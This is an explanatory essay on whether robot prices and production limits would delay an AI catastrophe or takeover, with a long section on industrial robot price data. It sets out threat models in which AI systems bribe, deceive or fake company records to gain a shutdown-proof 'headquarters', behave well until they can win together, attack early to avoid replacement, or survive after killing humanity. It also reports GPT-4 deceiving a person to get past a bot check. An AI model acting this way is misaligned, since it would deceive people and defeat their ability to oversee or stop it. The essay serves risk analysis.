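# Does the cost of robots limit how soon AI could cause a catastrophe?

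## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to answer it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on chips in data centres, while people still do most of the world's physical work, such as mining copper, driving trucks, repairing power lines and replacing failed chips. Some researchers nevertheless worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, either by killing very large numbers of people or through an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. How soon that could happen depends partly on what AI can do outside the data centre. The physical bottleneck is the claim that a lack of machines able to act in the world would delay what AI could otherwise do. In the most familiar version of this claim, robots are expensive, so any danger that needs them has to wait until they get cheap.

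The claim rests on the fact that an AI model can be copied much faster than a robot can be built. A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes moving a model with a trillion parameters, about a terabyte of data, from the computers that train it to the computers that run it. The transfer took about seven seconds, and a rival method takes about 1.2 seconds. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot 80 centimetres tall that hobbyists can build from mail-order and 3D-printed parts. Assembling one takes about three days. Tesla's full-sized Optimus has roughly 10,000 unique parts and no existing supply chain, according to The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*. Denain and Rivière (2026) begin *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale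 Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, with the point that even if robots' abilities jumped overnight, production would take time to catch up.

(The contrast flatters software a little. A copied model does nothing until it has a chip to run on, and somebody had to build the chip.)

### Four limits that people run together

"Robots are too expensive" can stand for several different claims, and people often offer evidence for one of them as if it settled another. Four are worth keeping apart:

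- **Price per robot:** what one machine costs to buy.
- **Number of robots:** how many machines the world's factories can turn out by a given date.
- **Robot ability:** what a machine can do without help, how quickly and how reliably.
- **Need for robots:** whether the outcome requires robots in the first place.

A low price does not guarantee that many robots are available. Suppose a company sells a humanoid that can do most warehouse work, at a fixed price of $5,000. Each robot needs 20 precision gear units, and the world's gear makers can spare two million units a year, so the company can build at most 100,000 robots a year. An AI system with a billion dollars could afford 200,000 robots, but it would have to wait for many of them. Cutting the price to $2,500 would lengthen the wait, because demand would rise and production would not. A real company would probably raise its price instead.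 That makes real prices harder to interpret, because a high price may mean either that the robot is costly to make or that too few exist.

Suppose instead that a toy company has sold ten million humanoids that can walk, wave and dance, but whose hands cannot turn a stiff valve or push a cable into its socket. Ten million of them would be no more useful than one for keeping a power station running. How long that remains true depends on why they fail at these tasks. If the hands are good enough and only the software is poor, an update with a better model could make all ten million useful within a day. If the fingers are too weak or have no sense of touch, somebody has to build new hands, and the problem is again how many can be made.

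People debating robot prices can easily overlook whether an AI system would need robots at all. It might instead get physical work done by paying, persuading or deceiving people, which is known as AI-directed human labour. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes today's AI systems as "bottlenecked by their need for human hands", and adds that the most dangerous actions need several people to go along with them. Cheaper robots are only one way around that obstacle. Robots are much harder to do without if the outcome in question is self-sufficient AI. Ajeya Cotra coined that term, and in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she uses it to mean AI and machines that could maintain and expand themselves if every human were gone.

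If an outcome does need robots, there must be enough of them, they must be capable enough, and somebody must be able to afford them. The outcome can't happen until all three conditions are met, so halving the price won't bring it any sooner if capability is the last to be met.

### Kinds of robot, and what is inside a joint

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the international standards body ISO, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. ISO classes an arm that a person steers from a distance the whole time as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. Such arms don't relieve a shortage of workers, because each one still occupies an operator.

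Industrial robots are the oldest kind in large-scale use. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm or similar manipulator with at least three axes of movement, usually bolted to a factory floor. ISO counts only the arm and its controller as the robot. The gripper or welding gun, the cameras and the program for the particular job are part of a larger "robot system", so the price of a robot doesn't cover everything in a working installation.

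A humanoid has roughly human form, usually with two arms and two legs, and its makers intend it for general work in places laid out for people. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision of the standard, requires a humanoid to have a body, head and limbs and to move like a human. Quadrupeds walk on four legs and mostly do inspection, security and surveillance. Wheeled robots range from warehouse carriers to vacuum cleaners. Most are vacuum cleaners, so a headline about millions of new robots may refer mainly to those. Drones fly, and the common kind has motors that drive the propellers directly, without the precision gearing that a walking machine needs.

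Most of the parts specific to a robot arm or leg are in its joints. The unit that moves a joint is called an actuator, and *Highly Integrated Sensor-Actuator-Controller Units for Modular Robot Design*, by Rader, Kaul and colleagues, describes one in detail. An electric motor spins a shaft. Motors of this size turn fast but with little force, and an elbow has to turn slowly and with more force, so the shaft drives a reducer, a set of precision gears that lowers the speed and raises the turning force, or torque. This unit's reducer has a ratio of 160 to 1, so if the motor turns at 3,200 revolutions a minute, the joint turns at 20, with up to 160 times the motor's torque, minus friction losses. The output passes through a hollow shaft that twists very slightly under load. Gauges on the shaft measure the twist, and from it the torque. Measuring the torque lets an arm yield when it bumps into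 somebody. Position sensors called encoders track the angles of the motor and the joint. Control electronics compare all these readings with the commanded movement and correct the current to the motor.

Reducers come in three main types, which Denain and Rivière match to parts of the body. Planetary gearboxes suit joints that bear heavy loads, such as the thighs. Cycloidal gearboxes are common in elbows, and strain wave gears, which are compact, go into wrists and fingers. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. The small Berkeley robot has 22 actuators, each with a drone motor, a motor driver, an encoder, bearings and a printed cycloidal gearbox. Chi and colleagues show that the same actuators can be rearranged to make a quadruped, a centaur-like machine or a wheeled base, so robots with very different shapes may compete for the same parts.

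### How cost falls with output

Many manufactured goods get cheaper as their makers gain experience. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern for aircraft in 1936, and it now bears the name Wright's law:

C(Q) = C₀ (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative output, meaning every unit made so far, and C(Q) is the cost of one unit at that point. Q₀ and C₀ are the output and cost at whatever moment the calculation starts, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Since b is hard to picture, people usually quote the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the conversion: the learning rate equals 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. (Cost estimators often quote the other side of the same figure. In GAO's *Unit Formulation*, from the US government's audit office,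 a curve with an "80 percent" slope is one on which costs fall by 20% per doubling.)

If a robot costs $30,000 and the learning rate is 20%, five doublings of cumulative production reduce its cost to about $9,800 (30,000 × 0.8⁵). The cost would fall to about $17,700 at a learning rate of 10%, and to about $5,000 at 30%. Five doublings require the total number of robots ever made to grow 32-fold, which is easy starting from 1,000 but a very large undertaking starting from ten million.

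The forecast also depends on whether one counts humanoids or joints. Suppose that companies have built 10,000 humanoids with 30 joints each, and that the robot industry as a whole has already made ten million joints of the same design. Multiplying cumulative humanoid output by 32, which is five doublings, would add about 9.3 million joints, slightly less than one doubling of cumulative joint output. A forecaster who counts humanoids would expect five rounds of savings on the whole machine, but one who counts joints would expect not quite one round on the joints, its most distinctive part.

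Some products do not follow the law at all. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts the learning rate of solar panels at about 20%, sustained for over four decades, but notes that most technologies, including bicycles and fridges, show no such pattern. Even when cost falls steadily with each doubling, experience may not be the cause. Matt Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, points out that the data would look much the same whether experience produced all of the fall or none of it. If cheaper materials or outside research caused the fall, building robots faster would not make their cost fall sooner.

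Wright's law describes the maker's cost, not the price the buyer pays. The price can be well above cost, or below it if a company is selling at a loss to gain market share. Price alone also doesn't account for improvements in quality. If a robot's hands become twice as useful and it still sells for $30,000, the buyer gets more for the same money. Economists correct for this with a quality-adjusted price, which would fall in this case.

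Wright's law relates cost to cumulative output, so to predict when cost will reach a given level, a forecaster has to assume how fast output will grow. At a 20% learning rate, cost falls by 20% a year if cumulative output doubles every year, by about 36% if it doubles every six months, and by about 7% if it doubles every three years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) explains that Wright's law and a fixed yearly fall in cost give the same forecast as long as cumulative output grows at a constant rate. The forecasts differ when that rate changes. For example, if a factory has made 100,000 robots and keeps making 100,000 a year, the first doubling of cumulative output takes one year, and the next four take two, four, eight and sixteen years. The cost of a robot reaches $9,800 after these five doublings, which take 31 years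 in total.

### How long growth takes

The doubling time is the time in which a quantity, such as yearly robot output, doubles. If it stays constant at T, the time needed to grow from N₀ to N is

t = T × log₂(N/N₀)

where the logarithm counts the doublings. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That takes ten years at one doubling a year and five years at two. For a growth rate quoted in per cent, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), with g the yearly growth as a fraction, so output that grows by 50% a year doubles about every 1.7 years.

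Raising the number of robots required from 100 million to a billion adds only 3.3 doublings to the formula. Halving or doubling the doubling time, T, halves or doubles the answer, whatever the target. Disagreements about exactly how many robots a catastrophe would take therefore tend to matter less than disagreements about how fast factories can multiply them, at least when the number is large.

No industry keeps a constant doubling time forever, and production of a new product tends to start slowly. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that early production of the Optimus robot would be "agonizingly slow" before it became "insanely fast" (Fortune, 2026). He has also said, as Electrek reported, that the "least lucky, slowest, dumbest" of the robot's 10,000 parts would limit the speed of the whole production line. Musk has a seller's reasons to promise fast production.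 His remark about the slowest part is more useful because it applies to any assembled product. For example, a factory that has run out of gears cannot finish more robots, even if it has plenty of motors.

### Delay and prevention

A limit prevents an outcome if no amount of waiting, spending or building can overcome it. Otherwise it only delays the outcome. The high price and small number of robots nearly always cause only a delay. No law of physics forbids a hundred million humanoids, and the formulas above give an estimate, however uncertain, of when there could be that many. It is harder to tell whether robots' limited ability prevents an outcome or delays it. If nobody ever works out how to build a hand that can do an electrician's job, whatever depends on such hands will never happen. But if somebody does so in 2032, the lack of such a hand will only have caused a delay, whose length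 nobody could have calculated beforehand.

Delay can still be very useful. While AI depends on people to keep its hardware running, people can notice that something has gone wrong, refuse to cooperate, or switch the AI off. They can also use the extra years to make AI safer. But if they don't act during that time, the catastrophe could still happen later.

The length of the delay also depends on when AI becomes able to direct a takeover. Suppose this happens in 2030, but a takeover would need a robot fleet that will not exist until 2034. The shortage of robots then causes a four-year delay. If companies have already bought such a fleet by 2029 to staff their warehouses, there is no delay, even if each robot costs the same as in the first case.

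There is also no reason to expect one figure to fit every catastrophe. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticizes forecasters for thinking hard about how good AI might get and very little about how hard particular technologies are to build, though a nuclear weapon is clearly harder to build than an axe. Plans for causing a catastrophe likewise differ in the machines they require. If there are 100,000 capable robots to start with, their number must double ten times before there are enough for a plan that needs 100 million, but there are already enough for a plan that needs 1,000.

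## Which catastrophes would need robots

An AI system might kill a great many people by misusing machines that already exist, such as weapons and power grids. It might gain lasting control over governments and companies while people keep doing the physical work. It might take control by force, with more or better weapons and factories than its opponents. Or it might kill everyone and continue alone. Only the last case clearly requires robots that can do the manual work people do now, and the suggested numbers range from two robots to millions.

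### Harm through existing systems

Software already controls much of the equipment people depend on. An AI that got control of a modern water system wouldn't need a robot to turn the main valves, because they already have motors. In a scenario from a 2025 exercise by the American research organisation RAND, an AI controls water and power supplies as well as robots and drones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could destroy civilisation, concludes that a robot body gives an AI more options but that an AI can have serious effects without one. It also cautions that experiments in which language models use software tools don't show that the models could run critical infrastructure reliably. Reliability matters less for sabotage, since breaking a power grid takes less skill than running one.

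A nuclear war would need no robots either. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considered several ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, such as misleading the people who make the decision, and found no plausible way for any of them to end in human extinction (summarised in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). But a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that such a war would be "cataclysmic" even though some people would survive it. The safeguards against it are computer security and the judgement of the people in command, neither of which depends on the price of robots.

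Robots could still add to this kind of harm if somebody hijacked them. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) counts self-driving cars, drones and household machines as robots, and warns that millions of them may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". A hijacker doesn't pay for the robots, so their price matters only because it affects how many other people have bought. Cheap robots could therefore make this danger arrive sooner. The robots would also have to be capable. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can't do much, and Vermeer and colleagues recommend, among other measures, that designers favour specialised machines over general ones.

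### Taking power while people do the work

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that an AI could take control without robots. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won power by using words to get millions of people to fight for them, rather than through their own physical strength. An AI that could entice or coerce people might do the same.

Stalin also came up in an online exchange between the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and a critic who thinks takeover stories neglect logistics. Byrnes asked why an AI could not rise as Stalin had, with no more than human intelligence and charisma. The critic replied that Stalin already held a powerful party post, was willing to wait a long time, and took over a country whose industry and supply lines other people had built. But the critic agreed that a successful AI takeover would probably look much like Stalin's rise. The example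 is therefore better evidence that an AI could take over slowly through existing institutions than that it could do so suddenly.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a different argument, from sheer numbers. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that AI systems are no cleverer than people, and that they can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for

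10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

in total, or about 300 million years. That is enough for some 300 million copies to work for a year each, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures: if each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be 30 million of them. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and multiply further.

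People could respond by switching the computers off. Karnofsky answers that the AIs would first look for a "headquarters", property where they could run servers without risk of a shutdown. They might use bribery, deception, threats or sincere promises to recruit human allies, who would rent the buildings and sign the contracts. They might also fake the records of a company that believes its AIs are working for it. Once they had a headquarters, they could hire more people, do research and build up military strength.

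All of this makes a good case that AIs could start a takeover without robots, but it's less clear that they could finish one that way. In Karnofsky's account, the AIs at headquarters set up "manufacturing robots to construct military equipment", and he expects that by then people will have put AIs in charge of many cars, robots and weapons anyway. Human allies could do the manufacturing instead, but the AIs would then have to keep a large workforce loyal, or unaware of what the work was for, until it was done.

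Getting people to do small jobs looks easy by comparison. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 used deception to recruit a person to get past a check designed to keep bots out, though a researcher had to operate the web browser for it. AI agents no longer need such deception, because RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets them hire people directly through software. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries within two weeks, though that figure doesn't measure how much work they have done. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent that hires someone can make use of that person's abilities, such as driving a car or moving heavy objects.

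The jobs on offer included taking a photograph and attending a meeting, which are much simpler than the work of overthrowing a government. People will run an errand without knowing its purpose, but some jobs make their purpose obvious, and each extra errand in a plan creates another witness. Robots would have an advantage here because they don't refuse orders or call the police. Cost is seldom the deciding factor, since an AI that can hire a person for $20 an hour has little reason to wait for cheaper humanoids unless it needs work that people would refuse or report.

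### Taking power by force

If persuasion failed, an AI would need some way to compel people. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that this might take very little killing. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 and lost control of its own affairs after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population.

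The calculation leaves out the German army, though. German troops had been fighting on Dutch soil for days before the bombing, and they occupied the country afterwards. An AI that followed the same strategy would need either machines or people who obeyed it to do what those troops did.

How many robots a hostile AI would need depends on what its opponents have. If a government and a hostile AI are both building armed robots and the price halves, each can afford twice as many, and the balance between them stays the same. Cheaper robots would favour the AI only if it could use them better than the government, buy more of them, or secretly control the government's robots. Karnofsky treats something like this last possibility as the default. In his scenario, companies and armies hand over more and more of their equipment to AI systems because doing so is profitable, and the systems behave well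 until they see a chance to win together. The price of robots could then matter a good deal, because it would affect how soon companies and armies replaced their workers and soldiers.

Industrial superiority raises the same issues more slowly. An AI with enough territory, factories and power stations could outgrow everyone else. It could begin without robots if it reached an agreement with a government that could staff the factories with its own citizens. But the number of workers would eventually limit its growth, and to grow further it would need machines that could replace them.

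The Existential Risk Observatory adds that an AI in control could cause human extinction later, by any means it chose, or not at all. If so, a shortage of robots might delay extinction by decades without delaying the loss of control.

### Why killing everyone could be self-defeating

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI takeover, has compared losing to a powerful AI with everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, points out that humanity would certainly lose in that case, but the AI might not win.

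His argument begins with electricity. Data centres draw their power from a grid. People run the power plants, other people make replacements for the parts that keep breaking, and both groups rely on further suppliers. Data centres also need new chips, because Heninger estimates that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. The supply chain for making GPUs is one of the most complicated in the world, with only a few companies, in different parts of the world, able to carry out each step. Much of what their engineers know is not written down, and they pass it on through apprenticeship. An AI that killed all these people would lose the power and replacement chips it needs to keep running.

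A sufficiently clever AI might be able to work out how to do everything itself, but Heninger argues that it would not know this until it had tried. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Good robots would reduce this risk but not remove it, because running a chip factory takes skill as well as hands. The AI could practise beforehand, but people would notice it learning to make chips or maintain a power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its intentions. It could also keep the skilled workers alive and force or persuade them to help. Heninger thinks that would be harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing, because the workers it needed would be scattered around the world.

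RAND's report on extinction reaches a similar view. It lists four things an AI would need to kill everyone: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to survive and operate "without human maintainers". RAND applied these requirements to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. In the pandemic case, The Sociable reports, RAND judged that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. RAND also judged that the AI's infrastructure would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

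The requirement to manage without people matters here because the last survivors would be so hard to reach. According to Vermeer's article, a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Isolated communities would also cut themselves off. To kill the survivors, an AI would have to keep acting after the power stations had lost their staff. The report could neither establish that the pandemic scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

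The Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI could hire or persuade people to do the work that RAND expected to require robots. That seems right for the early stages of an attack, but the AI couldn't rely on these people once they had died or realized what was happening.

### What self-sufficiency would take

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, turns this dependence into a milestone that people can forecast, the point at which AI could carry on with no humans left. Her definition of the AI population includes the chips, the power supply, the factories behind them and the robots that operate it all. An AI that was clever enough to run a power plant but had never been given one would not necessarily count as self-sufficient, because it might have to build the robots it needed while the grid was already failing.

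Robots would first have to maintain and repair the generators, the power lines and the buildings that housed the chips. At first the AIs could grow in number by improving their software to fit more copies onto the same hardware. Eventually they would need more chips, and robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers, and put up new buildings and power sources. Over longer periods the AIs would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

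Cotra thinks that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they killed the last human, or they would be killing themselves too. She thinks they could take over earlier, gaining firm control while they still relied on people for important physical tasks, and might then manipulate or force those people into building whatever else self-sufficiency required. She also doubts that physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the necessary abilities existed, since AI companies are already automating their own research and could buy or build the slower parts of their supply chain. She says this is a guess, and it assumes that earlier AI systems will already have automated much of the physical industry by then.

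Weaker versions of the milestone still rely on some people. In her debate with Timothy B. Lee, who expects full self-sufficiency decades later than she does, Cotra asks about an AI population that needs only a thousand unskilled workers to do what its millions of robots can't. The workers would wear cameras on their heads and earpieces through which the AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks the number of people would be far larger, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are so spread out. For example, a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work still needs someone in Chile.

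Lee makes a strong point about geography. If an economy needs the physical labour of ten million workers and robots do 99% of it, the remaining 1% amounts to 100,000 full-time jobs. But if that work arises unpredictably at a million sites, and one person can cover only two of them, the AI needs 500,000 people, most of whom will be waiting at any given time.

The more people an AI still needs, the more its dependence on them also protects everyone else. An AI that relied on tens of millions of workers, and on the farms, hospitals and towns that supported them, would have reason to keep much of civilisation going. One that needed only a thousand workers could do without nearly everyone. Neither would be self-sufficient by the strict definition, and the robots that replaced the other workers might be ordinary commercial machines bought to save on wages.

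### Starting from two robots

Byrnes thinks the dependence argument greatly overestimates how much machinery an AI would need at the start. In the same online exchange, he imagined that everybody dies at once and leaves behind a single AI about as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and controls two crude robots. It can run another copy of itself whenever the robots find another chip and panel, and it gains another robot to work with whenever they build one from scavenged parts. There are GPUs in ordinary houses and vast numbers more in data centres. Students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control, and Byrnes expects a good engineer could improve on their hands with easily found parts.

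Byrnes also expects the AI could eventually make new chips. The existing supply chain is complicated partly because manufacturers need to keep costs down. An AI with no competitors could use simpler machines that work very slowly, and build enormous numbers of them. He grants this would take a long time but sees nothing to stop it.

His critic answered that the grid would collapse within days, and that generators would fail within weeks or months without maintenance. Byrnes had included the solar panel to avoid this problem. He acknowledged that many home systems shut down when the grid does, but thought that an engineer with car batteries and some wire could get around that. The critic conceded that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild the supply chain, though "painfully and slowly", but still doubted that the first dangerous AIs would fit that description.

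Much of the disagreement is about how much computing power the AI needs. The terabyte-sized model whose transfer LMSYS timed would fill about 42 home graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If each card draws 350 watts and a typical rooftop panel averages about 70 watts over day and night, the cards need about 210 panels, or the roofs of roughly a dozen houses. They also need batteries and fast connections to each other. Two clumsy robots would have a lot to carry and wire before the first copy could run. Byrnes expects future AI to need much less hardware, which would make his scenario a good deal easier. If he's wrong, the AI would probably need to have prepared the site in advance.

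Existing chips would probably last for years. Heninger estimates five to seven years, while Byrnes expects decades if an AI keeps them cool and clean. Even the shorter figure leaves years to scavenge, and unused chips in warehouses should keep for longer. Electricity is the more urgent problem, followed by the robots themselves, which also wear out. A small fleet would have few robots to spare for repairs. Another participant in these debates guessed that surviving for more than a few years would be hard even with 10,000 robots. Nobody has tested any of this, and the estimates come from people imagining how they would manage in the AI's place.

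Whether price matters depends on how many robots a catastrophe would need. At $20,000 each, two robots cost $40,000, 10,000 cost $200 million, and ten million cost $200 billion. In Byrnes's scenario, money is no obstacle, and the outcome depends on whether the robots can do the work. If ten million robots were needed, both the price and the rate of production could delay the catastrophe by years.

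### An AI that doesn't need to survive

The dependence argument so far assumes an AI that wants to survive and plans carefully, as Heninger acknowledges. He assumes this because an AI with long-term goals would usually have to survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals might not care about survival, but it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources, so he thinks it would be less likely to attack. He allows that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do the equivalent.

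The assumption could also fail if a person who wanted mass death directed an AI towards it, since that person might not care whether the power stations kept running. Or an AI might overestimate its abilities and discover too late that it couldn't run the grid.

Even a careful AI with long-term goals might attack before it can survive without people, if it thinks it would have a lower chance of achieving its goals by waiting. Heninger gives good reasons to think that an early attack is unlikely to achieve those goals, but his argument doesn't show that waiting is more likely to. If the AI expects its developers to replace it next month with a system that has different goals, waiting might give it a 1% chance, and an attack with a 5% chance of success would look attractive. People who count on an AI not to attack while it still needs them would therefore want it to have something to gain by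 waiting.

A reckless AI would still face the practical problem that RAND identified. It could cause the collapse of civilisation without robots, but the collapse would cut off its power and it could no longer pursue the survivors. It would probably kill fewer people than an AI that had prepared to operate without people. Deliberate heating of the climate is a possible exception, because the damage would continue after the factories had stopped. RAND's report also notes that the survivors of any collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

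| Outcome | Robots needed | Could their price matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass harm through existing systems | None | Hardly. Cheap robots would give attackers more machines to hijack. |
| Takeover while people do the work | None at first, since people can substitute for them | A little, for work that people would refuse or report |
| Takeover by military or industrial superiority | Possibly many, unless the AI commands enough human soldiers and workers | Yes, but a lower price also helps the AI's opponents |
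| Extinction, after which AI survives | Two crude ones in Byrnes's scenario; millions in the economy that Cotra and Lee discuss | Yes if it takes millions, no if a handful will do |
| Collapse that destroys the AI as well | None for the collapse; perhaps some to reach isolated survivors | Not for the collapse. For full extinction, ability and power supply matter more. |

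## Industrial robot prices and deployment since 1990

Factories have been buying robot arms for decades, so there is a long record of what happens when robots get cheaper. Most of the figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, which collects them from robot makers and national associations. An arm cost roughly half as much in 2005 as in 1990, and it was a better machine. Factories installed about six times as many robots in 2025 as in 2004, an average increase of 9% a year.

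### How far prices fell

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which used to run the survey with the IFR, found that robots in 2004 cost on average 46% less than in 1990. According to *Robot investments surge to record levels* (2005), the average time between failures had also risen by over 200%, and accuracy had improved by close to 70%. The UN estimated that a robot of a given performance cost less than a quarter of its 1990 price.

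*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) reports similar price declines in six rich countries. Prices fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, which works out to 4.5% a year. Adjusted for quality, they fell to about a fifth of their 1990 level, or about 10% a year. These figures come from the IFR's own price indices, so they don't independently confirm the UN's.

The 10% figure depends heavily on the starting date. Graetz and Michaels also report that quality-adjusted prices fell by only around 50% between 1993 and 2005. If prices in 2005 were a fifth of their 1990 level, they must have been about two fifths of that level in 1993. This implies that they fell by about 26% a year from 1990 to 1993, and by under 6% a year over the next twelve years.

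The fall in unadjusted prices also slowed. *Robot orders rocket to an all time high* (2000) reports that prices in 1999 were 40% lower than in 1990. If the UN measured both years in the same way, prices fell by 5.5% a year from 1990 to 1999 and by about 2% a year from 1999 to 2004.

### How the IFR measured quality

Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2021) explain in *Tracking the Rise of Robots* where the adjusted figures came from. Each year, five multinational manufacturers gave the IFR their list prices and technical characteristics for two clearly defined models. The IFR then attributed 20% of a robot's price to the control computer, 40% to mechanical parts that improve over time (arms, drives, sensors), and 40% to parts that stay much the same, such as casings.

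The IFR used the US price index for computers to adjust for improvements in the robot's computer. For the mechanical parts that improved, it tracked how much a robot could lift, how precisely it could repeat a movement, how fast its joints turned and how far it could reach, and assumed that the cost of these parts would rise in proportion to the improvement. Suppose a robot cost $100,000 in 1990, and a robot twice as good on all four measures cost $50,000 in 2005. Doubling the $40,000 cost of the improving parts means the 2005 robot would have cost $140,000 in 1990. The adjusted price has therefore fallen by 64% rather than 50%, before any allowance for the better computer.

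That assumption is about the cost of making improvements, which can be very different from their value. A carmaker that spot-welds doors may gain little from an arm with twice the precision. But that precision may be worth more than all the other improvements combined if it lets an arm fit a connector that the previous model always missed. List prices can also differ from what large customers pay.

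About 90% of robot makers were European or Japanese, and Jurkat and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the fall in current-dollar prices to exchange rates. The UN's 46% fall is in "constant 1990 US$", which probably means that the UN converted currencies at 1990 exchange rates, not that it corrected for inflation. The UN compared robot prices with wages by dividing a price index of 54 by pay that had doubled in money terms, which gave 27. That calculation makes sense only if neither figure is corrected for inflation. If the 46% is indeed uncorrected, robots became more than 46% cheaper relative to goods in general.

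### Prices after 2005

The IFR stopped compiling these indices after 2005 because they took a lot of work and raised compliance problems. Jurkat and colleagues fill part of the gap with average prices, calculated by dividing the total value of robots sold in a country by the number sold. This measure is cruder because a small arm that packs biscuits counts the same as a large one that lifts car bodies.

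| Series | Period | Total change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN and IFR prices, unadjusted | 1990–2004 | −46% | −4.3% |
| List prices in six countries, unadjusted | 1990–2005 | about −50% | −4.5% |
| List prices in six countries, quality-adjusted | 1990–2005 | about −80% | −10% |
| The same, from a later start | 1993–2005 | about −50% | −5.6% |
| Average price, North America | 1990–2019 | −53% | −2.6% |
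| Average price, Germany | 1990–2019 | −50% | −2.4% |
| Average price, China | 2007–2019 | −38% | −3.9% |

Average robot prices in a single country can change sharply for reasons that have little to do with technology. South Korea's average fell from $44,300 in 1996 to $19,450 in 1997, then rose to $41,230 in 1998, around the time the won collapsed in the Asian financial crisis. Italy's rose from about $63,000 in 2000 to $173,000 in 2008. The strong euro can explain only part of that increase, because Germany's average rose by 38% over the same years. Italian factories may have switched to much larger robots, or the Italian figures may have come to cover something different.

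Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Robot Quality*, tried to separate changes in robot prices from changes in quality in Japan between 1990 and 2018. They calculated average prices from the Japan Robot Association's figures for the value and number of robots sold for each combination of industry and use, such as spot welding in car factories. They then divided the average price by a Bank of Japan index that is meant to track the price of a robot of constant quality, which gave them a measure of quality. If the average price falls by 10% while the price of a given quality stays the same, buyers must have moved to robots that are about 10% less capable.

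The Bank's index fell until about 2010 and then stayed almost flat, while the average price kept falling, and faster than before. Because there are several reasonable ways to average such varied prices, Fujiwara and colleagues tried twelve. On most of them, quality per robot rose by about 1% a year in the 2000s. In the 2010s it fell on ten of the twelve, by an average of 2.9% a year on measures that leave out extreme prices and 1.2% a year on broader ones. Factories were buying more of the cheap, simple robots, and the quality they got per yen rose little.

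These results depend on how well the Bank of Japan adjusts its price index for quality, and it doesn't disclose its method for robots. In 2008, it treated old and new models as equivalent in 38% of cases in the wider category of machinery that includes robots. If it missed real improvements, its index would be too high and the estimates of quality too low. Fujiwara and colleagues also point out that they can't capture progress in software. A better program could make a ten-year-old robot arm far more useful without changing any price in their data. This is a serious gap in assessing the physical bottleneck, because better software is the improvement one would most expect from advanced AI.

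Industrial robot prices sometimes rise. According to *机器人“价格战”，快要打不动了* (2026), an article on the robot price war from the Chinese magazine 凤凰周刊, Chinese makers of industrial robots, including Inovance and Efort, raised their prices during 2026, mostly by 5% to 15%.

### How many robots factories use

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the IFR's September 2026 press release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed just over 600,000 new robots that year, up 11%. Of these, 354,000, or 59%, were installed in China.

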